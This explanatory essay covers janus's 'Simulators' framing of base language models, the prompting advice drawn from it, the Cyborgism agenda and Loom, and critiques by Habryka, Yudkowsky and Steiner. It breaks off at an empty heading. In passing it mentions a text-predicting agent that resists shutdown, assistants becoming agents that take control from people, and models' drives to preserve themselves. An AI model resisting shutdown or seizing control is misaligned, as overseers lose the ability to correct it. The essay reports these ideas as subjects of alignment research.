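# The simulator framing as a guide to using language models in research

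## What does "Simulators" say, and what prompting advice follows from it?

The simulator framing is a way of thinking about language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. The pseudonymous researcher janus set it out in "Simulators", a post on the forum LessWrong in September 2022, while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text works like a simulation engine. In this view, the engine has no character of its own, and it simulates the authors, characters and conversations in its output. The idea interested researchers who work with these models partly because it leads to practical advice on what text to give a model to get good thinking from it.

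"Simulators" is about base models, which are language models that developers have trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of human writing. A token is a word or a piece of one. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. The text a user supplies is the prompt. To produce more than one token, a program samples, which means it draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The resulting passage is a completion, and two completions of the same prompt usually differ. Conditioning means narrowing what the model is likely to write by choosing the text that comes before. Instruction tuning is further training, by examples, human feedback or other reinforcement learning, that makes a base model answer as a helpful assistant.

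The language model janus knew best was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Janus spent hundreds of hours with it, first through the text game AI Dungeon and then through OpenAI's programming interface, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a printed collection of janus's posts. Gwern Branwen's *GPT-3* (2020), an early collection of samples, found the model good at satire, fiction and poetry but weak on common sense and facts. By 2022 many users were already using a tuned version. The essay *Using GPT-3 to augment human intelligence* (2022) recommended OpenAI's default, text-davinci-002, because tuning let users prompt less carefully. Even so, its author resubmitted each prompt at least five times, kept the most fruitful answers, and found that the model gave the wrong birthplace for Pope Linus.

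### What training rewards

Janus begins with the training objective. Training turns a sentence such as "The answer is a question" into a series of prediction problems. After "The", the right continuation is "answer", after "The answer" it is "is", and so on. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model minimizes its average penalty by matching its probabilities to how often each token follows the preceding text in human writing.

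An ideal predictor of human writing produces true statements only as often as the writers did. If 70 of every 100 pages with a certain opening go on to repeat a myth, it gives the myth a 70% probability. It doesn't favor helpful answers either, since many questions in human writing are followed by another question or a joke.

Anyone who types a question into a base model has chosen a kind of document, whether they meant to or not. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) ran into this with GPT-3 before "Simulators" existed, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, and janus's own guide to prompting began as an adaptation of their paper. When they wrote "Translate French to English:" and then a French sentence, the most common failure was a second French sentence. With OpenAI's own format, the model sometimes produced blanks or underscores, as if for a student to fill in. Both outputs are reasonable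 continuations of some document, but not of a translation. Reynolds and McDonell fixed this by labeling the first line "French:" and ending the prompt with "English:", which leaves almost nothing to write except a translation. They concluded that, in general, a prompt should be inconsistent with the continuations you don't want, as well as consistent with the one you do.

The effect was large. Reynolds and McDonell scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model, OpenAI's format without examples scored 18.7 in their rerun, while the two plain labels scored 33.3. The labels also beat OpenAI's format with ten solved examples, which scored 27.9. On the smaller Babbage, the labels raised the score from 15.9 to 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 achieved with ten examples. This was one task, which they chose as an illustration because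 they were short of time and money.

### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

Earlier writers on AI risk, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorted advanced AI into a few types. An agent pursues a goal, an oracle gives true answers, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one specific job. Janus compares GPT-3 with each type and finds that none fits.

Training does not reward GPT-3 for what its words go on to cause, because during training it predicts tokens that people have already written and never acts on its own output. This is a reason not to see it as an agent that wants to predict text well, although the agent is the most tempting category. Such an agent should steer towards text that is easy to predict, seek to improve itself, and resist being shut down before it could predict more. The argument depends on training having produced a network that does what the objective rewards,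 and Janus leaves open how to test that.

"Simulators" argues that GPT-3 is not an oracle, because it was trained to continue text realistically rather than to give correct answers. A model that could only say true things would do badly at continuing a crank's posts. In the post's best-known example, a user told the AI to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself, and the first thing it produced was the correct answer. janus's explanation is that the instruction changed who was answering in the text, not how hard the model tried. The post finds "genie" and "tool" to be poor descriptions for a similar reason. A base model can be prompted to follow orders or do jobs because text sometimes depicts people doing so, but it wasn't trained specifically for either.

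The "supersmart" story is one user's report, with no count of failed attempts, and there is also a reason to be wary of the trick. *Meta Programming GPT*, written before GPT-4 existed, describes giving a future model a story in which someone asks a superintelligence how to cure cancer. The model might work out what a superintelligence would really say, or it might write what people think one would say. A model that predicts human text is more likely to do the second, because people wrote every superintelligent speech in its training data. Reynolds and McDonell published an example of this problem. They gave GPT-3 a story about an "Expert Generator" that finds the person best qualified to answer any question, and asked how humankind should make sure that artificial general intelligence is aligned (that it pursues what people intend). In GPT-3's continuation, which is quite good as fiction,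 the machine beeped and displayed the name of Elon Musk, surprising the narrator, who had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist.

### The simulator and its simulacra

Janus introduces a new category, the simulator, for a predictive model that generates text by repeatedly sampling its next step, and calls whatever appears in the text a simulacrum. A simulacrum can be a person, a committee, or a process with no goals, such as a program printing its output. Janus compares a simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student sitting an exam, but the student's wrong answer doesn't show that the laws rule out a right one, since another student under the same laws can give it. Similarly, people who say "GPT-3 can't do this" are often describing only the simulacrum that one prompt set up.

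The first piece of advice that follows from this is to try several quite different framings before concluding that a model can't do something. A good answer proves that the model can produce it, but a bad one may only mean that the prompt led the model to simulate a character who lacks the ability. If all the framings fail, that should count as real evidence that the model lacks the ability. Otherwise, anyone who believes the model has it could always blame the prompt, and no result could prove them wrong.

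The same distinction supports what janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of competence up to the model's own. The name adapts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A better predictor does not automatically give better answers, since it also gets better at continuing a confused undergraduate's essay. The user therefore has to write a prompt that implies a competent author, though describing a genius won't let the model exceed its own abilities.

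The translation test gives a rough check on whether praising a character's competence in the prompt improves the output. Reynolds and McDonell also tried a prompt in which a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates" the phrase. It scored 26.5 on Babbage, against 23.5 for the plain labels, and 32.9 on Curie, against 33.3. Once the format had made the task clear, praise added a little on Babbage and nothing on Curie. Reynolds and McDonell had more faith in situations that imply the wanted behaviour. If you ask outright for a partner who explains things thoroughly and says when you are wrong, you may get a comic scene in which the partner always says you are wrong, with growing exasperation. A dialogue between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities, and they thought it would maintain them more consistently.

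### Setting up a process

A base model's output is fed back into its prompt, so a long completion is a process in which each sentence conditions the next. Janus thought that tests made of closed questions had hidden this. If the model must give its answer in the first token, it has to do all the computation in a single pass through the network. If it can first restate the problem, list the options and check them, it gets many passes, and each can build on the text from earlier ones.

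The order of reasoning and verdict matters a great deal, because once a verdict is on the page, the likeliest continuation is a defence of it. Reynolds and McDonell warned that reasoning after a premature verdict only rationalises it, and this happened in one of their own examples. They gave GPT-3 the function f(x) = x*x, asked for f(f(3)), and added the line "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." The completion opened with the answer 27, then correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, and still concluded that f(f(3)) is 27. The correct answer is 81. Asking for steps therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will work through them before answering, or that they will affect the answer.

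Janus uses this point against a proposal, discussed at the time, to have a much stronger future GPT predict a solution to the alignment problem written 2000 years from now. If the prompt worked as intended and the model treated the page as a real article from that future, an all-knowing predictor would write out the solution. But a finite one has to produce the article in the order in which articles are written, which is probably nothing like the order in which anyone could discover the result. Because a paper states its finding in the abstract, the model would have to commit to a solution before doing any of the work, and the rest would be a plausible write-up of a guess. Janus suggests having the model predict the writing of people who are still working out the solution.

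### A worked example

Other researchers soon restated the advice in terms of probability. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), Jozdien analysed janus's strategy by treating the model as a prior over worlds. The prompt sets a condition, and the model returns worlds that meet it, weighted by how likely they were before the prompt. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also hold that large language models can be viewed as predictive models of the world. They argue that careful conditioning could make these models both safe and powerful to use, but warn that the approach raises potentially fatal safety problems.

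For everyday prompting, it is easier to think about documents than worlds. A user can estimate the probability of a completion by considering each kind of document the prompt might belong to, multiplying the probability of that kind given the prompt by the probability that such a document would continue that way, and adding up the results. This calculation doesn't assume that the network keeps a list of document types.

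Suppose a researcher gives a base model only the line "How can we tell whether a language model is hiding what it knows?" That line might appear by itself in a list of essay topics, under a magazine headline, on a question site with two lazy replies, or occasionally at the top of a serious discussion. Most completions will resemble the more common kinds of page.

Now the researcher puts the same question inside a thread on a small technical forum. The opening post describes an experiment: the poster trained a model to withhold certain facts, tried two methods of detecting this, and found that they disagree. A reply follows from someone who has run something similar. It begins "Two explanations fit that pattern, and they come apart if you" and there the prompt stops. The likeliest next words describe a test that would separate the explanations. No verdict is due yet, and a magazine article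 has become a very unlikely continuation. (The experiment had better be a real one. If the researcher makes it up, the replies will make up results to match.)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of the documents matching the bare question are expert discussions, and that the added framing is 20 times as likely to appear in those as in the rest. The framing then multiplies the odds of an expert discussion by 20, from 5 to 95 up to 100 to 95, so the expert share rises from 5% to about 51%. That ratio of 20 determines how far the share moves. If the researcher had instead added "the world's greatest genius replied", and that phrase were half as common in expert discussions as elsewhere, the share would drop to about 2.6%.

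Even at 51%, nearly half the completions come from some other kind of page. The advice therefore goes together with sampling many times and choosing among the results, since five independent completions would include at least one in the expert manner about 97% of the time. An answer in the expert manner can still be wrong, as real forums show.

### The evidence behind the post

"Simulators" is a conceptual essay, with no controlled test that gives the same model the same questions with and without an expert framing. A footnote cites prompting results from elsewhere, including a 400% gain in GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists when the prompt looked like Python code. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* gives that trick as an example of what janus learned from the framing. A later rerun on OpenAI's davinci-002 supports only half of it, because the Python prompt beat a prompt with 32 solved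 examples but did no better than a plain request with no examples. On ten-item lists, accuracy was about 25% with the solved examples and about 60% with each of the other two prompts, so the examples had lowered accuracy and the Python format hadn't raised it.

The same *Preface* is sympathetic to the simulator framing but reports limits from experience. It is hard to write a document that a base model would be likely to continue with, say, bug-free code for exactly the features you want. Its author, who lived in janus's group house in the summer of 2023, recalls that the residents had trouble getting even the base version of GPT-4 to play a truly helpful assistant for long, and that they tried and failed to predict stock prices with it.

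The post was long and dense, and many people learned its argument second-hand. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised it on Astral Codex Ten in January 2023, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) released a reading on 29 January. Alexander applied the idea to ChatGPT, then two months old, describing it as GPT playing a single character, the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. He found the picture persuasive but was unsure whether it gave alignment researchers any insight they couldn't get by thinking about agents directly.

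## How did the Cyborgism agenda put simulated researchers to work?

In February 2023, janus and Nicholas Kees Dupuis (NicholasKees on LessWrong) turned this way of prompting into a research agenda. Their post *Cyborgism* proposed that alignment researchers learn to steer base models by hand and use them to extend their own thinking. Connor Leahy of Conjecture coined the name, which describes a pairing in which the model supplies varied text and ideas and a person supplies all the goals.

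### The case against automated research assistants

OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand more and more alignment work to AI systems, with people overseeing them. NicholasKees and janus thought this was wasteful and dangerous. A base model doesn't hold to a goal, loses coherence in long documents, has no fixed sense of its own situation, and behaves erratically. A developer has to fix these problems to build a research assistant, but the same fixes would help to turn the model into an autonomous agent that could take control away from people. The assistant is only good for narrow tasks until the fixes succeed, and by then a dangerous agent is probably not far off, which leaves little time to use the assistant on alignment.

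Cyborgism argued that building an oracle instead of an agent doesn't avoid the problem. To answer hard questions well, an oracle has to break them into parts, keep track of those parts and know the current facts, so it needs much the same repairs as an agent.

Cyborgism instead proposed leaving the model alone and looking for work that suits it. Because a base model has no goal to return to, a small edit can steer it into almost any line of thought. Its short context lets it approach a problem without earlier assumptions, which is hard for someone who has been stuck on the problem for a month. It has no settled identity, so it can write as almost anyone and reason from premises that are false or impossible. Its erratic quality is a fault only when every answer has to be reliable, as in a public chatbot. A researcher can throw away the bad outputs and keep the best, and high variance makes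 exceptional outputs more likely.

The agenda relied on the argument from "Simulators" that a base model predicts how a text will continue and doesn't push it towards an outcome, so the goals have to come from the person. NicholasKees and janus pictured thinking as a journey in which preferences nudge the path at critical points. An AI agent's preferences sit inside a neural network where nobody can read them, so a researcher who delegates work to an agent lets a second, hidden set of preferences shape the result. NicholasKees and janus wanted only the person's preferences to steer the work.

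### Loom and janus's procedure

In the appendix "Testimony of a Cyborg", janus describes how the method developed. While playing AI Dungeon in 2020, janus learned that GPT-3's first attempt was usually far worse than what it would produce after enough retries. Each retry took 15 seconds, and the game could not keep several versions of a story. Janus saved the alternatives in linked Google documents, then in a diagramming app, and finally built a web page that ran many copies of the game and displayed up to a dozen completions side by side. By choosing among them, janus could steer the text without writing a word. In one story a character described a "Loom of Time" for pruning and weaving possible futures, and a later branch included its operating manual. After getting direct access to GPT-3, janus built Loom.

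Loom shows completions as a tree. The user can generate more text from any point, jump between branches, prune them and edit them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described a writing interface of this kind and tried it with five users, who co-wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of fiction with GPT-3. They also worked out that a program should branch where the model spreads its probability over several tokens. At some points the model gives more than 99% of the probability to one token, and forcing a different one produces nonsense.

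To develop an alignment idea, janus puts it into a story, a comment thread, an instruction manual or a collection of quotations, and has the model continue the text. Janus samples several completions, keeps one and continues from there, usually branching again within a paragraph. The number of completions depends on how soon a satisfactory one appears, and ranges from under 5 on average to over 100. The posts call this manual iterative rejection sampling, or curation. Janus writes mostly fragments, such as the first half of a sentence or a single word. The largest tree of completions came to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300.

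*Language Ex Machina* is one example of the output. The base model code-davinci-002 wrote this essay from a prompt consisting of the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code" and an opening quotation mark. A person curated the text on Loom and occasionally made small edits. The introduction includes a warning that not everything in the essay is true, and most of the essay's links lead to addresses that don't exist.

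For alignment work, janus used the method to explore new concepts, imagine futures shaped by AI, and turn outlines into drafts. Simulated alignment researchers expanded and criticised ideas in dialogue, and simulated users of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, commented on the drafts. GPT-3 was good at generating elaborate proposals in the style of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It became a running joke that any idea a collaborator suggested had already appeared in janus's GPT output days or months before.

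### Why choosing among completions works

Suppose 5% of a prompt's completions are good. The probability that at least one of N independent completions is good is 1 − 0.95^N, which is about 23% for 5 completions, 90% for 45 and 99% for 100.

Frequent branching helps even more. Suppose a useful argument needs four good paragraphs in a row, and each has a 5% chance of being good if the ones before it were. A researcher who samples whole four-paragraph passages will need about 160,000 of them, on average, to get a good one. A researcher who picks a good paragraph before going on to the next will need about 20 samples per step, or 80 paragraphs in all. This assumes the researcher can recognize a good opening paragraph before seeing what follows it.

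Each choice also gives the model some human direction, because the chosen text becomes part of the prompt. Choosing one of N completions adds at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The limit is therefore 2.3 bits for 5 completions and 6.6 bits for 100. Gwern Branwen's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* counts bits the same way for AI-generated pictures. Picking one of four images adds at most 2 bits, so five to ten rounds add at most 20. A short text prompt adds at most about half a bit per character.

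At that rate, 13 typed characters could give as much direction as a choice among 100 completions. Writing the text directly is therefore better for anyone who already knows what it should say. Curation is worth the time spent reading completions when a person can recognise a good passage but couldn't have written it, and janus says that many of the styles in those trees are hard to write by hand.

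The person still has to recognise a good completion, though. If 5 out of 100 completions are good, someone who spots all of them but also mistakes 10% of the bad ones for good will accept 5 good completions and about 9.5 bad ones, so only about a third of the accepted text is good. Sampling 1,000 completions instead doesn't change that proportion. A reader of *Language models are multiverse generators*, a post on the idea behind Loom, worried that the idea is compelling mostly because people are so good at reading meaning into text. The reader pointed out that chess engines such as Stockfish also generate branching futures, but the same essay about Stockfish would seem much less insightful.

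### Working instructions

In May 2023 members of the project published a guide for newcomers, based largely on experience with code-davinci-002. It recommends a temperature from 0.5 to just above 1. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. If one token is four times as probable as another, a temperature of 0.5 makes it 16 times as probable, and a temperature of 2 makes it only twice as probable. Lower temperatures tend to cause repetition, and above 1.5 the output is gibberish for most purposes.

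The team generated five to ten completions at each step near the start of a tree, where they wanted variety, and fewer than three a few levels down. If a promising branch got stuck in something boring, they raised the temperature or the number of completions again. The length of each completion is partly a matter of taste. Long completions may develop a story in more interesting ways, but they take longer to read and their formatting can go wrong. Short ones give more control but cost more, because the program must resend the whole prompt with every call.

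A bare question makes a poor prompt for a base model, so the guide suggests showing the behaviour you want, for example by quoting a historical figure who is already talking the right way. It reports that dialogues work particularly well. It also recommends letting a language model help write the prompt, since people's word choice and rhythm reveal more than they intend. The user should know the subject, because otherwise it's hard to write the first prompt or catch invented facts.

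Drift does much more harm in some tasks than in others. In a story, an odd turn can pass for the author's intention, and the model continues from it. In a scientific paper, one false claim makes the text look like a bad paper, so the model is more likely to continue it as one. The guide calls the first kind of task variance-friendly and the second variance-hostile. It classes technical alignment research as mostly variance-hostile, because there are probably few ways to design an aligned AI. Finding viable theories or new experiments seemed to be beyond the models of the time. Moral philosophy looked more promising, as did parts of a research project such as reviewing literature and writing up results.

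For this reason the guide suggests exploring with a base model, for example by generating many possible directions or questions, and then refining the best ones with a tuned chat model, which reasons and recalls facts more reliably. The team used code-davinci-002 as the base model and the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT as the tuned one. They acknowledged that GPT-4 was a more capable generation of model, so their experience can't separate the effect of tuning from that of general ability.

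### What janus got out of it

In *Cyborgism*, janus reports that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was still too weak and contributing to the field is difficult anyway. It hadn't helped much with writing "Simulators" either, and base GPT-3 models weren't strong enough to be very useful for technical work such as formalising ideas. The period of intensive use had lasted only about six months.

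Janus credited hours of daily use with large indirect benefits. It had taught janus in 2020 why models do better when they reason step by step, about two years before most people recognised it. It had also supplied the ideas in "Simulators" and helped janus notice oddities such as mode collapse, a tuned model's tendency to give similar answers each time. Janus expected skill at steering models to carry over to stronger ones, starting with the next generation.

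These are plausible benefits of spending a lot of time with a model and paying close attention. They are weaker evidence that simulated researchers are useful, because janus learned by watching the model and learned very little from the simulated researchers' answers to alignment questions. Nobody in the project compared the same researcher's work with and without Loom, and the post says much of its evidence is anecdotal.

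### Objections

Several readers of *Cyborgism* pointed out that the person would become the bottleneck. They cited Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that gives the maximum speedup of a job when only part of it gets faster. If the human part takes a fraction h of the original time, the whole job can go at most 1/h times as fast, however quick the model is. A researcher who can delegate half the work can at most double their pace, and one who spends 60% of the time reading and judging can work at most 1.67 times as fast. One reader said they would be very surprised by even a 50% improvement.

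Curation can also add work. Choosing one paragraph from a hundred 100-word completions means reading 10,000 words, which takes 40 minutes at 250 words a minute. Another reader answered that researchers should keep people in the loop for as long as they can, even if fully automated systems eventually overtake them. NicholasKees and janus agreed that speeding up existing work would have limited benefit, and hoped instead that people could do kinds of thinking they couldn't do before. Amdahl's law doesn't rule that out, since it applies to a fixed job, but janus's results don't yet show it happening.

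Others doubted that the person stays in control. One said the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether someone controls the cyborg they are part of. A defender replied that working out how to tell was the point of the research. Another critic liked the agenda but thought it was false to say without qualification that the human does the steering, because the model's text also shapes where the pair goes next. Janus's own story supports this objection, since janus neither chose nor expected the premises under which the Loom manual appeared.

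Reynolds and McDonell found that when an interface makes it easy to generate text but hard to edit it, users become passive and rely almost entirely on the model's output. They were adding easier editing, notes separate from the tree, and ways to join branches by hand, so that people would contribute more. By this standard, someone who only chooses among the model's outputs has only weak control.

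The practice also carries psychological risks. A reader who had done something similar described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, being hurt by things the characters said, and losing sleep. The model would also continue any negative line of thought it was given. Janus recognised the experience and agreed that the practice was psychologically fraught. Janus thought that seeing many completions at once helps, because it shows how arbitrary each one is, but that only psychologically resilient people should do this work.

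The authors worried most that better thinking tools would help the people making AI more capable as much as those making it safe. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools, and if necessary keeping the work secret or shutting it down. They also saw that the more the tools helped, the harder it would be to keep them within the alignment community.

A second danger is that records of people steering a model are the data a developer would need to automate the steering. *Cyborgism* warns against the temptation to do this, yet its longer-term plans include tuning models on data from people steering them. It calls for care but gives no rule for telling when such tuning has gone too far.

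### What became of the agenda

The first organised attempt came that spring at AI Safety Camp, an online programme that forms volunteer research teams. Eleven participants worked on six projects, although the team's leader fell ill at the start. The projects included Scaffold, an app that simulated the Alignment Forum to show users what comments a draft might attract, and Cyberduck, a plugin for the note-taking app Obsidian that asked users questions to prompt their thinking. The team reported that it had built tools, written essays and practised using Loom, but it reported no measured gain in research.

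That summer janus and Dupuis became mentors at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) lists them among the 15 mentors of a cohort of 60, and also lists a workshop on exploring base models with Loom.

In July 2024 Dupuis and Sofia Vanhanen released Pantheon, an interface in which AI characters prompt the user rather than the reverse. *Pantheon Interface* (2024) explains that the user types out a train of thought, and characters called daemons interrupt with comments and questions. The developers had wanted base models to play the daemons, and had written prompts for characters with interesting personalities. But the user's text looked nothing like those prompts, and combining the two always made the characters produce nonsense. They therefore used chat models for the daemons and a base model only to guess the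 user's next thought, which they said was far from the best use for a base model.

Pantheon also had the model choose among its own comments. By default, a daemon first lists many possible comments and then narrows them down to one, favouring surprise to avoid repeating stock replies. An early user who looked through the discarded comments often found better questions there than the one the daemon had picked. Either Dupuis or Vanhanen replied that they had noticed the same thing. They expected to move on to other projects, and Vanhanen went on to co-found Mosaic Labs, where her work includes new interfaces for language models.

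There is little sign of an organised effort in 2025 and 2026 to speed up alignment research this way, and the field has largely adopted the research agents that the agenda warned against. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* topic page was still a stub in June 2026, and the titles of its newest posts were about brain emulation and tools for conversation. Loom has a small following, and a version for Obsidian, celeste's *Loom* (2023), had about 6,300 downloads by February 2026, nine of them in the latest week.

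Janus is still studying language models. *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026) grew out of a meeting in November 2025 with janus and two colleagues from Anima Labs, a nonprofit research institute. Its listed subjects include the difference between simulator and persona, models' drives to preserve themselves, and what long interactions reveal that fixed tests miss. This continues the part of the work janus had found most rewarding, learning about the models by spending time with them.

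## Is the simulator picture right, and does the advice need it to be?

In January 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed "Simulators" and concluded that its core thesis was wrong. He also thought people had drawn confident but unwarranted conclusions from it. Some had ruled out the possibility that a base model could be aware of its own situation. Others had predicted that language models could never outdo people, even at tasks where models had since done so, or that scaling them up would be safe because it would only produce more faithful simulations of human writers. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum later wrote that nobody seemed to disagree with "Simulators", violet hour pointed to Habryka's review and to a more qualified criticism by the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

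### Predicting an author and being one

Habryka built on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. An actress who plays you so well that she makes exactly the mistakes you would make isn't necessarily as error-prone as you are.

His clearest example uses a hash function, which turns text into a fixed-length string of characters. Computing a hash is quick, but a good hash function leaves no shortcut for working back to the original text. Suppose someone picks a random password of eight lowercase letters, hashes it, and posts the hash followed by the password. This takes the person one quick calculation, but a model reading the page from the top sees the hash first and has to predict the password. There are 26⁸ possible passwords,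 about 209 billion, so finding the right one by trial and error takes about 104 billion attempts on average. A model that can't do this can only spread its probability evenly over the possibilities, for a penalty of about 38 bits, while a model that could crack the hash would have almost no penalty.

Training therefore rewards an ability that the author never needed, even if no model ever acquires it. Habryka added that simulating the author would not help, because the author started from the password and then wrote the two items in reverse order. He expected models to do some simulating when they predict text, but also a lot of ordinary problem-solving, such as when the text contains a sum or a hard geography question.

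The hash example is a good argument against the idea that a model predicts every page by running a copy of its author. It isn't an argument against everything in "Simulators", which never treated human ability as a ceiling. Janus wrote there that something able to predict everything would be more formidable than anyone it predicts, which is close to Yudkowsky's point.

Yudkowsky also thought it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, since their task is different from being human and harder. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering people who think training on human text can't produce superhuman abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job,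 Not Its Species* also draws the parallel between brains and language models. If both learn by predicting, we can't infer how either thinks from the training task alone.

### What the word "simulation" refers to

Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, agreed with Habryka that language models are predictors and probably don't work by running a simulation forward in time. He thought the post's insight didn't depend on janus's choice of the word "simulator". Bostrom's 2014 list of AI types had no place for language models, and the idea of copying intelligence out of a pile of data would have sounded crazy at the time. Davis also found the word "simulacrum" useful for a character such as ChatGPT's assistant, which people easily mistake for the AI itself.

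Habryka was happy to drop the word, but said that most of the post's sentences would then stop making sense, because they describe a process that moves forward in time. Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong writer, answered that the text is such a process. He gave a correct and a mistaken reading of each of several claims people make with the framing.

| Claim | Correct reading | Mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|
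| GPT is a simulator. | Sampling text is a simulation. Its state is the text so far, and the model supplies the rule for getting to the next state. | The model contains a picture of the physical Earth and runs it forward to find the next token. |
| GPT can simulate many different people. | Sampling can produce long passages that read like many different people. | A sentient copy of a person is thinking inside the model. |
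| Simulacra know facts, and GPT doesn't. | Some prompts bring out a fact more easily than others, and no prompt is neutral. | The model tracks what each person in its simulated world knows. |
| If GPT solves a hard problem, it may be simulating a non-human intelligence. | It has learned clever rules from predicting text that took cleverness to write, mixed up with habits that keep its output close to human text. | A model that gets good at reversing hashes is about to escape and take over the Earth. |

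Steiner put a question mark next to the last mistake. None of his correct readings requires an inner copy of a person. Another commenter thought it would be clearer to say that GPT currently produces simulations, because "GPT is a simulator" suggests that we know what GPT is like inside and that it will always behave this way.

Habryka replied that such a loose sense of "simulation" predicts very little, because almost any system that feeds its output back into itself would qualify. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero plays a game forward move by move as it searches, but calling it a simulator doesn't help anyone predict its next move. Steiner answered that a base model differs from AlphaZero in a way anyone can check, because it continues in the style of its prompt. AlphaZero wouldn't finish a game in Magnus Carlsen's style even if you showed it his opening moves, since its training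 rewards winning and removes other ways of playing.

Another commenter suggested predicting a base model's output by working out what real-world process most likely produced the text so far and what that process would write next. Habryka said this was little more than a description of the training task, and he thought it couldn't be accurate for a model whose knowledge is broader than any real author's. The commenter, who was only talking about base models, said it is hard to get one to combine kinds of knowledge that rarely occur in the same person. Their example was a rap about the benefits of blood donation that also handles the evidence well. Getting such a rap often means writing a prompt that implies the rare author who could do both.

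Habryka is right that the rule restates the training task, but it is still useful for writing prompts. The advice to imply a competent author works as long as the output depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles, even if the network contains nothing like a simulation. Habryka also objected to the conclusions that a base model can't be aware of its situation or can't become dangerous with scale. Those conclusions require evidence about the network itself, which a description of its output can't provide.

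In a review of their own post, Janus wrote that it contains mostly "obvious and uncontroversial things" and that people who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it. Janus still thought it was worth writing because it gave people words for things they had struggled to express. The blogger nostalgebraist at first thought the post would be obvious to anyone who had worked with GPT models, but later found it useful to have a name for mistakes that had previously just felt wrong.

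### Can a simulated researcher find something new?

Before GPT-3 existed, Steiner predicted that a language model trained on medical textbooks and asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease would produce what people have said about curing it. Finding an unknown cure takes many logical steps that gradually narrow the possibilities. Steiner called this process search, and thought a model working by association lacked it.

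When a reader quoted this under "Simulators", janus called it an excellent description of the difficulty but thought a GPT-like model could in principle do the work. Such models probably do some search inside the network already, and larger ones should do more. A model trained on all of medicine might also form better concepts than people have, and so find in one intuitive step a cure that would take people years of experiments. The model can also search explicitly by writing out a chain of thought, and people can create training data that records the kind of search a problem needs if ordinary writing doesn't. Janus acknowledged that the technical difficulties might make this approach less competitive than other methods.

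Steiner admitted that he had badly underestimated how useful written-out reasoning would be, but he still worried about safety. He argued that a process that quickly finds a cure for Alzheimer's isn't reasoning like a human, so simulating it isn't safe by default, unlike simulating a person writing a diary.

Written-out search is also vulnerable to drift, the problem that makes scientific papers hard for base models. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, described a chess analysis in which the model writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't, then continues as if it had been. If each step had a 1% chance of such a mistake and no mistakes were corrected, a 100-step argument would be free of mistakes only 37% of the time. People also make mistakes, but they often notice and fix them. Users in 2023 disagreed about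 how well ChatGPT could do this, and one never got it to work out for itself that its chess moves were illegal.

Part of what a cure requires isn't in any text. One reader of "Simulators" would give a simulated researcher what a real one gets, including a laboratory and the ability to run real-world experiments. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that neither cancer nor Alzheimer's has a single molecular cause, and that data that scientists need still has to be produced at the pace of natural ageing.

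"Simulators" cites one experimental result as evidence that a predictor can outdo the examples it learned from. The Decision Transformer, published in 2021, is a GPT-style network that learns to play games or control simulated robots by predicting records of past behaviour. Each record lists the situations, the actions taken and the total reward still to come. To use the trained model, you fill in a high reward and the model predicts the actions that go with it, much as you might write a prompt that implies an expert author and have a language model predict the next paragraph. Janus wrote that this method had produced state-of-the-art results after training on random behaviour.

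A commenter who had run the experiment pointed out that this was wrong. The original paper used random data only for a toy problem, finding short paths through a graph. On standard simulated-robot tasks, a Decision Transformer trained on random data performed only 4% as well as one trained on data that included expert behaviour. Janus thanked the commenter and promised to correct the post.

Asking for success works only if the training records contain enough successes, and it can also lead the model to copy choices that succeeded by luck. Suppose a bet pays 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, while a safe choice always pays 50. Every record with a reward of 100 shows someone taking the bet, so a model asked for 100 will bet, even though the bet pays only 1 on average. In later tests on robot-control benchmarks, a simpler method that discards the low-scoring records and imitates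 the rest matched or beat the Decision Transformer.

Imitators can beat their teachers in a more modest way. DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained to imitate experts at many tasks, matched or exceeded them on about a third. This can happen partly because experts make random slips, which a model can average out. If 80% of experts would take the right step at each point and the rest would go wrong in various ways, a model that always picks the likeliest step will be right every time. But this only works if most experts are already right, and on an unsolved research problem they usually aren't.

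There is no proof that training a model on prediction limits it to what people already know, but the post's best evidence that it takes a model much further didn't hold up. What current models discover is weak evidence either way, because developers no longer train them on prediction alone. In 2024, a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question academic for that reason.

### Does the framing lead to better prompts?

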